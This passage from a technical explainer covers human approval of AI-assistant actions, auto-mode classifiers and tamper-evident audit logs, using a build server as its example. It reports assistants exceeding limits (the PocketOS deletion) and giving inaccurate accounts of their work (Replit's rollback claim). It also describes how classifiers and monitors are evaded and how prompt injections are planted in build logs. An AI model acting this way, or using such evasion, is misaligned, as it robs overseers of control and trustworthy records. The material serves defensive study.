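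In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest. However, most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

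User review can fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the assistant act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, as when a user saw `python3 cleanup.py` on a phone screen.

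### What a clearer request can do

A request can also look harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoices into a file. The assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

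The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and gave each volunteer one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
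| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, though it doubled the time per decision. It is less certain that stating the consequence works better than showing a full log. After adjustment, stating the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as each screen led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

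Even with the worst screen, volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many ordinary ones. Real work is much closer to what Anthropic's testers saw.

### A model in place of the reviewer

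Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default.

Harmless actions such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, skip the classifier. Everything else goes through a fast yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with more careful reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the output of earlier commands. The assistant therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and a line planted in a build log never reaches it. By contrast, the reviewer in OpenClaw's auto mode can read command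 output.

Anthropic measured the first version on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | allowed it | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | allowed it | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure matters most for a server because it comes from real sessions in which the assistant was trying to help. It is also the least precise figure, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

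In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. On ci-3, it could similarly treat "free some space" as permission to delete the release archive.

In the later study, the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, a very small gain for 1,053 interruptions.

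Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, so the test is little evidence of how well it works.

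### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose an assistant makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The rate is invented, but it makes the effect of habit easy to see. In 100 days the developer answers 10,000 requests, of which about 10 are harmful:

| Who decides | Share of harm caught | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual approver | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| The same person, after 50 prompts in a session | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
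| The classifier, on the testers' commands | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| The classifier, on real overreach | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

If h is the share of harmful requests and c the share of those that the reviewer catches, the chance of approving at least one harmful request among n is

1 − (1 − h(1 − c))ⁿ

For the habitual approver, this is about 8% in one day and 82% over 20 working days. With a classifier that catches 89%, it falls to about 20% over 20 days. That is much better, but still not enough protection for a server with the only copy of a release archive. The classifier would also block about 40 harmless actions in the 100 days, if the 0.4% rate applied here. The assistant can usually find another way after a block, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

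Reducing the number of harmful requests that can succeed helps as much as reviewing requests better, which is another reason to limit what the account on ci-3 can do.

### Does the decision reach the program that acts?

A careful decision to approve or reject an action is useless if the software doesn't follow it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both that rejected work does not happen and that approved work does. Both tests are needed because a system could pass the first by refusing everything, or the second by running everything.

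The researchers began with 100 tasks from a simulated online shop, such as canceling orders and changing addresses. They ran each of three models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) on every task twice from the same starting point, once with approval and once with rejection. They then checked the shop's records instead of relying on the model's account. None of the 300 rejected actions happened, but 7 of the 300 approved ones were not finished.

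In a larger set of 3,300 runs, all with approval, the models left 68 (2.1%) unfinished. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek for 6. In one of the paired tasks, the user had approved canceling two orders, but GPT-6.1-Sol canceled one and asked again about the other. Some unfinished runs were reasonable, as when the model stopped to tell the customer about a price difference it had found. Repeating the exact scope of the approval in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol from 142 to 150 completions out of 150, but those runs covered only 30 tasks, so the gain could be due to chance. Repeating the scope didn't reliably help the other two models.

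The models were not the worst part of the chain. Deng and colleagues also tested software frameworks that developers use to build assistants, and public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting online services into automatic routines:

| Software | What went wrong | How often in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | after a pause, it recorded the approval but never ran the approved step | 336 of 672 approvals |
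| Google ADK | when two approvals arrived in one combined reply, it ran only one action | all 3 tasks, with each model |
| Agno | it made a transfer that the user had approved only if a reserve remained, after another payment had used the reserve | all 4 approved cases, with each model |
| n8n workflows | the protected action ran after the person chose Reject | 4 of 59 workflows |

The CrewAI failure came from the code that resumes paused work. A corrected copy completed all 672 approvals. With Google ADK, sending the two approvals separately avoided the loss. These rates don't predict how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble and repeated them many times.

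The n8n failures are the most alarming because actions went ahead after a person rejected them. Three of the four workflows never checked the person's answer, so one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would have passed a check that only confirmed they had an approval step.

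A lost approval can do damage too. If the developer approves clearing the cache on ci-3 and restarting the build service, but only the cache is cleared, she may put her phone away believing that builds are running again. It would be worse if she had approved stopping a faulty release and the release continued.

#### The proposed audit

Deng and colleagues propose running the same request twice from the same state, once with each answer. The auditor then compares the person's decision, the tool call that the model produced, the action that the framework started, and what actually changed. The first mismatch shows where to look:

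- If the model never produced the approved call, the problem is in how it interpreted the decision or kept track of unfinished work.
- If the call exists but the framework dropped it or used an outdated one, the problem is in scheduling.
- If the action ran after a rejection, the workflow isn't using the answer.

The toolkit recalculates the results from stored records and scans n8n workflows for rejection paths that ignore the approver's answer. It correctly sorted all 140 of its makers' artificial examples, but its accuracy on faults they didn't design is still unproven.

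A team could run a simple version of this experiment in an afternoon on a temporary copy of ci-3. A tester asks the assistant to run `prune_cache`, rejects the approval request and checks that the files are still there, then repeats the test, approves the request and checks that the files are gone. The team should also restart the gateway while a request is waiting and answer two requests at once, since the framework failures appeared only in conditions like these.

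### Guarded Commits: no valid approval, no credential

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) aim to make a missing or outdated approval stop the action automatically. In most systems, someone clicks to approve an action in one program, while another program holds the credential for it. A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't show what she saw, and the program that acts may never check the entry.

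OpenClaw's approval binding already ties an answer to a particular command and file. Guarded Commits ties it to the whole workflow as well:

1. When the workflow starts, a transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy and notes the current state of a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not change.
2. The reviewer sees the evidence that the policy requires. The system stores a copy of it in the ledger with her decision.
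3. The assistant requests the irreversible action from a separate program, the adapter, which alone holds the credential.
4. The adapter runs the action only if the workflow actually passed through the required approval, the policy and ledger state are the ones fixed at the start, and the item is identical to the one she approved. If the system reused an earlier decision or made one by rule, that must also meet the policy's conditions.

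For ci-3, the adapter could hold the only key that can publish a release. If a colleague changed the release after the developer approved it, the adapter would not publish it. If the assistant skipped the approval step, it couldn't publish the release, because it wouldn't have the key. The "transaction" covers only this check, so it can't undo a published release or roll back other steps.

The workflow plan checker gave the right answer on all 999 artificial plans, some of which had a missing or misplaced approval. The researchers also reconstructed 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The data included the item under review for 252,386 of these decisions, and in every such case the reconstructed copy matched the original.

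They then used these records to estimate how many reviews a system could skip by reusing the decision from an identical earlier case. It could skip only 0.9% of reviews for code changes. For writing suggestions it could skip 72%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. Under a rule that skipped review of short, low-risk translations, the outcome differed from the human one in roughly 63% of the cases the rule added. A difference isn't always an error, but these results are poor support for replacing approvals with past behavior.

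Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their design with any approval system in actual use. The old records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers had to invent those for their tests. Their work shows that a system can keep and check such records, but it is still unknown whether it would prevent failures that ordinary approval systems miss. A valid record also doesn't guarantee that the decision behind it was good.

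### Does every action pass through the gate?

Users often waive approval in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

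The software can also have gaps. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that load skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. They found that 31 of 89 verified vulnerabilities remained exploitable under the strictest usable approval settings.

A team that regularly sees approval prompts therefore can't assume that they cover every action. Withholding the credential, as Guarded Commits does, is a stronger safeguard than relying on the assistant's software to request approval. At PocketOS, the assistant had a working token and could delete the volume without anyone's approval.

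### Fewer approvals, or one for every action?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence for asking every time. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

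One group had to approve every action, and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for the group to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. After adjustment, its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

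The rules failed because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The group that reviewed each action individually approved only 40% of the same actions. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. However, Yan recruited some of the third group later, so people were not assigned to groups fully at random.

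In the second group, the model had removed only harmless requests, yet people were no more careful with those that remained. This weakens the case for showing fewer prompts, but sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce the fatigue that builds up over a day or a year.

Other arguments for asking every time are sound. A person may know that a colleague is in the middle of a release, which no classifier can detect. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. In their survey, 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

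Few people can review every action carefully for long. After 50 prompts, about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a command that they should have refused. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off, which leaves them less protected than a few well-chosen prompts would. Sandboxing can remove many prompts without relying on a model's judgment.

Fewer approvals are therefore better for most work, but only if firm limits cover the actions that no longer need approval. On ci-3, measuring directories needs no approval, and deleting old cache files should take one clear request. The assistant shouldn't be able to delete the release archive at all, so that nobody can approve it by habit. The developer might then see two or three requests a week, few enough to read properly.

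## Audit logs: what is recorded and how tampering is detected

An audit log is a record of requests, approvals and actions that the team keeps so that others can check them later. If a colleague finds next week that files are missing from ci-3, the approval request will no longer be on the developer's phone, but the team can use the log to work out what the assistant did.

### What one action should leave behind

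A reviewer needs to know who asked for what, what the assistant proposed, which version of the policy applied, who approved it and what she saw, what ran, and with what result. For the cache cleanup, four entries could hold all of this:

```
1  14:04:52  PROPOSED
   asked by   dana, enrolled phone, session 118
   request    "Free some space on ci-3 and restart the build service"
   action     prune_cache {"min_age_days": 14} on ci-3
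   policy     revision 12: ask a person

2  14:07:10  APPROVED
   by         dana, enrolled phone
   answers    entry 1
   shown      ci-3, /srv/build/cache, older than 14 days,
              3,812 files, 61 GB
   scope      once

3  14:07:11  STARTED
   under      entry 2, use 1 of 1; policy revision 12
   program    prune_cache, fingerprint 9b27..., account cleanup
   arguments  min_age_days = 14

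4  14:07:49  FINISHED
   result     success: 3,815 files deleted, 61 GB freed
   file list  in the restricted store, fingerprint e04c...
```

Restarting the build service would get its own log entries. The program deleted three more files than the developer saw, because three files became more than 14 days old while the request was waiting. The difference is harmless here, but a reviewer can notice it only if the log records both the number of files the developer saw and the number deleted.

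The policy revision appears twice in case an administrator changes the rules between the proposal and the run. The revision number is useful only if the team also keeps the text of revision 12. "Use 1 of 1" guards against an assistant carrying out one approved action several times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how this can happen when an assistant retries a step or resumes after a crash.

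Existing logs often lack these details. Shah and Kathrotia of Google cite a study that replayed old assistant logs through a program that checks for broken rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

The gateway and the program on ci-3 should write the log entries, because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. For example, Replit's assistant gave incorrect information about whether a rollback would work. A log can include the assistant's explanation if it's labeled as model output, but the explanation isn't evidence of what ran.

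Text from outside can also mislead a reviewer. In the replay study, a single planted line defeated a simple check of the text's origin in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this. The entry "asked by dana" shows only that her enrolled phone sent the request, so a thief with the phone would leave the same entry.

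### A hash chain

Someone who can edit the log could add a line to entry 2 so that the developer appears to have approved deleting the releases. A hash chain makes such an edit visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody can find other data that has the same one. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

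hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The sign ‖ means "followed by", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. For three entries, say the proposal, the approval and the result, the chain is:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

A toy version works with small numbers. Let the entries be 412, 205 and 630, and let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the entry and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, the hashes are 412, 977 and 917. An intruder now changes the second entry from 205 to 206. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 978 where the log has 977. If the intruder corrects that hash as well, the reviewer gets 948 for the last one, and the log still has 917. (Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone could cheat the toy rule by choosing convenient numbers.)

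A more careful intruder can still succeed. He can cut off the third entry with its hash, which leaves two entries that fit together perfectly. He can also change the second entry and recalculate every later hash, since the formula is no secret. To catch either, the reviewer needs a copy of the latest hash that the intruder couldn't change:

| What the intruder does | Log alone | Log and a separate copy of h₃ |
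|---|---|---|
| Changes e₂ and leaves the hashes | detected | detected |
| Cuts off e₃ and h₃ | not detected | detected |
| Changes e₂ and recalculates h₂ and h₃ | not detected | detected |

The copy covers only the entries that existed when the gateway made it. If the gateway makes one copy an hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish its hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, and logs split into two versions.

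### Keys that change after every entry

A machine that is often offline can't keep sending copies of its latest hash. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for this case, and the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. They add a secret key to the chain. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both know the first key, A₁. In simplified form, the logging machine then does the following for each entry j:

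1. It calculates the chain's new hash, hⱼ.
2. It stores zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ), a fingerprint that only someone with the key Aⱼ can produce.
3. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over ci-3 at 15:00, after the four entries above, and finds A₅. To forge the approval in entry 2 he needs A₂, which he can't calculate from A₅ because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine can calculate every key forwards from A₁, so it detects a rewritten entry even though nobody kept a copy of the latest hash. The intruder can't read the old entries either, because ci-3 encrypts each one with a key derived from Aⱼ and then deletes that key.

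The intruder does hold the current key, so he can write whatever he likes from 15:00 on. He can also delete the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, and that preventing one takes hardware such as a disk that can be written once, or a printer. (They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.)

A log that stops after entry 2 is harder to judge, since its two entries are genuine. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a finished log ends with a closing entry, and the intruder can't produce one for an earlier point. A log on a build server may never close, so it would need something similar, such as an hourly entry. The scheme also depends on the machine deleting its old keys, and a snapshot of ci-3 that included its memory could preserve one.

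Schneier and Kelsey themselves say that a machine with a constant, reliable connection should just send each entry to the trusted machine. This applies to ci-3 because it is nearly always connected to its gateway. Evolving keys make more sense for a laptop or a device in the field.

### Trees with short proofs

With a chain, proving that one old entry is genuine means handing over every later entry as well. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. For the four entries on ci-3, a simple tree looks like this:

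a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)
p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)
root = H(p ‖ q)

To prove that the approval is in the log, the team gives an auditor e₂, a and q. She calculates b, then p, then the root, and compares the result with a root she saved earlier. She doesn't need the developer's request or the list of deleted files. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same kind of tree, in which a change to any record alters every hash above it.

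The proof for a log of N entries contains about log₂ N hashes, so doubling the log adds one hash. For a million entries, the proof has 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Crosby and Wallach include it because they don't trust the logging service, which may be run by the people an auditor is investigating. Their program handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second. But the proofs only help if auditors ask for them. A dishonest service could also show the developer one tree and the auditor another, and they would find out only by comparing roots.

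For one server with a few hundred entries a day, a hash chain with copies stored elsewhere is enough. A hash tree is worth the extra work when outsiders audit a large log that they shouldn't read in full.

### Exeora and OpenShell

These techniques protect what is in the log, but they don't add important facts the log omits. Two current products differ greatly in what they record.

Exeora is a small open-source project that connects an assistant to one project directory on a developer's machine. The machine connects outward to a gateway, and the assistant gets ten tools, including ones for reading files, editing files and running commands. The audit log records which tool ran, how it ended and how long it took. According to the project, it never records the arguments or the output. An entry such as "run_command, success, 38 seconds" reveals no secrets, so you can show the log to someone else,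 as the project advertises.

An investigator also learns very little from it, because the entry would be the same whether the command had cleared the cache, deleted the release archive or printed the deployment key. This kind of log works much better with named actions. A reviewer who read "prune_cache, success" would know roughly what had happened, even without the number of days.

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an assistant in a sandbox and checks its outgoing connections against a policy. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, each attempt produces an entry with the program, the destination, the decision and the reason. If the assistant followed a planted instruction to upload the deployment key, the log might contain:

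```
NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(64) -> files.example.net:443
  [policy:-] [reason:no matching policy]
```

OpenShell also keeps a numbered history of each sandbox's policy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell CLI Reference* lists the commands for reading it:

```
openshell policy list ci-3
openshell policy get ci-3 --rev 12 --full
```

The second prints revision 12 in full. When a sandbox loads a changed policy, it logs the policy's hash, which should let a reviewer find the revision that applied to a particular connection.

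| Event on ci-3 | Exeora's log | OpenShell's log |
|---|---|---|
| A script clears the cache | a command ran, its outcome and duration | perhaps that a program started |
| A script deletes the release archive | the same | the same |
| `curl` tries to upload the deployment key | the same | program, destination, decision and reason |
| An administrator loosens the network rules | not among the listed contents | a new policy revision |

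OpenShell's log is far better for investigating a leak, but neither log would establish what happened to the missing files. None of the event types NVIDIA lists covers a program changing or deleting a file it is allowed to access.

OpenShell's records can also be incomplete. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes their collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". The program that writes them to the console has a queue of 1,024 lines and drops new lines when the queue is full. OpenShell rotates each type of log file daily and keeps only three files of each type, and with Docker those files are lost when the container is removed. A team that may need the records a week later has to send them elsewhere before then, which OpenShell can do but doesn't by default.

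The supervisor, the part of OpenShell that enforces the policy, keeps these files where the assistant's programs can't reach them. This improves on the arrangement described in *Accessing Logs*, an older NVIDIA page, in which users opened a shell inside the sandbox to read the files.

### Secrets in the log

Exeora's caution is justified because a log that keeps all output also keeps any key the assistant prints, possibly for years. OpenShell's full records include the command line of the program that opened a connection, so a password typed into a `curl` command could end up in them too.

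Some designs record only part of each tool call. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes a server that records the arguments and a short summary of the result, but never the full response. The server blanks out any argument whose name suggests a secret. This works for an argument called "password", but a key inside a shell command would probably still be logged, because that argument is called "command".

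The analytics server from Gnosis, a blockchain project, blanks out secrets in a similar way and also stores hashes of the arguments and results. A reviewer who has a copy of a result can check it against the stored hash. But a hash hides little when the original data has few possible values. The `prune_cache` action accepts only whole numbers from 7 to 90, so anyone can hash all 84 possible requests and see which one matches.

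Shah and Kathrotia avoid this by using a keyed hash, which an outsider can't calculate. They put the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people. This suits ci-3 well. The main log would contain the action, its arguments and the number of files, and the names of the deleted files would go into the restricted store. The team could delete those names after 90 days without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only their hash.

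Schneier and Kelsey's log offers finer control over what each reader can see. Every entry has a type, and the trusted machine can give a reader the keys for only some types. An auditor could then read all the approvals on ci-3 but none of the command output, and still check that nobody had altered either.

Leaving arguments out of the log altogether is too cautious for a live server. The AI company's stored conversation may contain them, but the team would then depend on that company's retention rules and on a record the team didn't design for auditing.

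### Between the tool calls

Even a complete record of tool calls can omit the cause of a mistake. Suppose the developer begins by telling the assistant never to touch the releases. The assistant then reads a very long build log, and the harness makes room by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary that leaves out her instruction. An hour later, the assistant proposes moving old releases to another disk. The tool log shows the proposal but not the omission that led to it.

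Shah and Kathrotia call such a step a state transfer, because the harness moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four places: the model's current input, the history of the session, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside world of files and programs. The harness should write a record at each of eight transfers:

| Transfer | What happens on ci-3 |
|---|---|
| Observation | the model receives a build log |
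| Context assembly | the harness loads instruction files and old memories |
| Compaction | a summary replaces the older conversation |
| Memory write | the assistant saves "the cache fills up on Fridays" |
| Consolidation | the harness merges several such notes |
| Action | `prune_cache` runs |
| Rollback | the harness restores an earlier state |
| Delegation | a sub-agent receives part of the job |

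Each record contains hashes of the input and output, labels for the text's source and trust level, and the hash of the previous record. For a compaction, the record also lists the user's instructions before and after, so a reader can see if any were dropped. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

Rollback can also fail if the harness restores the files but the server that runs the model still holds working data from the abandoned attempt. In one cited study, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

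To test the idea, they wrote a harness component in Python and put it through 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless. The rest contained one of six kinds of fault, 20 runs of each, such as a dropped instruction, an approval that ran again after a rollback, or a sub-agent exceeding its permissions. They compared their records with a log of tool calls only, and with a common tracing format that records each stage of a run:

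| What the log contained | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of the run | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, with simple checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The simple checks compare hashes, names and labels, and need no model. They missed instructions that were lost when a summary reworded them. Knowing which text fed into which step mattered most for finding the cause. Without this information, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

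These results are less impressive than they look, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them. A bad summary never enters a tool log, so the log's low score was almost guaranteed. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs testing with live models on real systems. The experiment does show that the simple checks add little overhead. Most took about 12 to 22 microseconds, a compaction took 82, and a thousand records fill about half a megabyte.

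The method also assumes that the harness records events accurately and that nobody who runs it can rewrite the store. An attacker could flood the harness with events or find a route that it doesn't log, and both problems remain unsolved.

### When the log can't keep up

An audit log cannot stop an action by itself. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and even a perfect log would only have recorded it. Someone watching the log can prevent the next action, for instance by revoking the machine in Exeora, which immediately closes its connection.

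A program can be designed to act only after it has written a log entry. Documentation for one of Microsoft's assistant projects includes this rule, "Audit before acting". The program writes an entry marked "pending", performs the operation and then records success or failure. Entry 3 on ci-3 serves the same purpose as the "pending" entry. If entry 4 never arrives, the team knows that the cleanup started and that someone should check how far it got.

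OpenShell does the opposite when its queue is full, dropping log lines so that its other work can continue. This is reasonable for thousands of routine connections but a poor rule for file deletions, because the missing entry may be the only important one.

On ci-3, however, requiring a log entry before every action could block the repair. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the disk holding the log never fills up, but ci-3's disk is full. If the log is on that disk, the program can't write its "pending" entry, so it won't run the cleanup that would free space. The gateway should therefore keep the log on its own disk and require an entry before any action that changes something, but not before measuring a directory.
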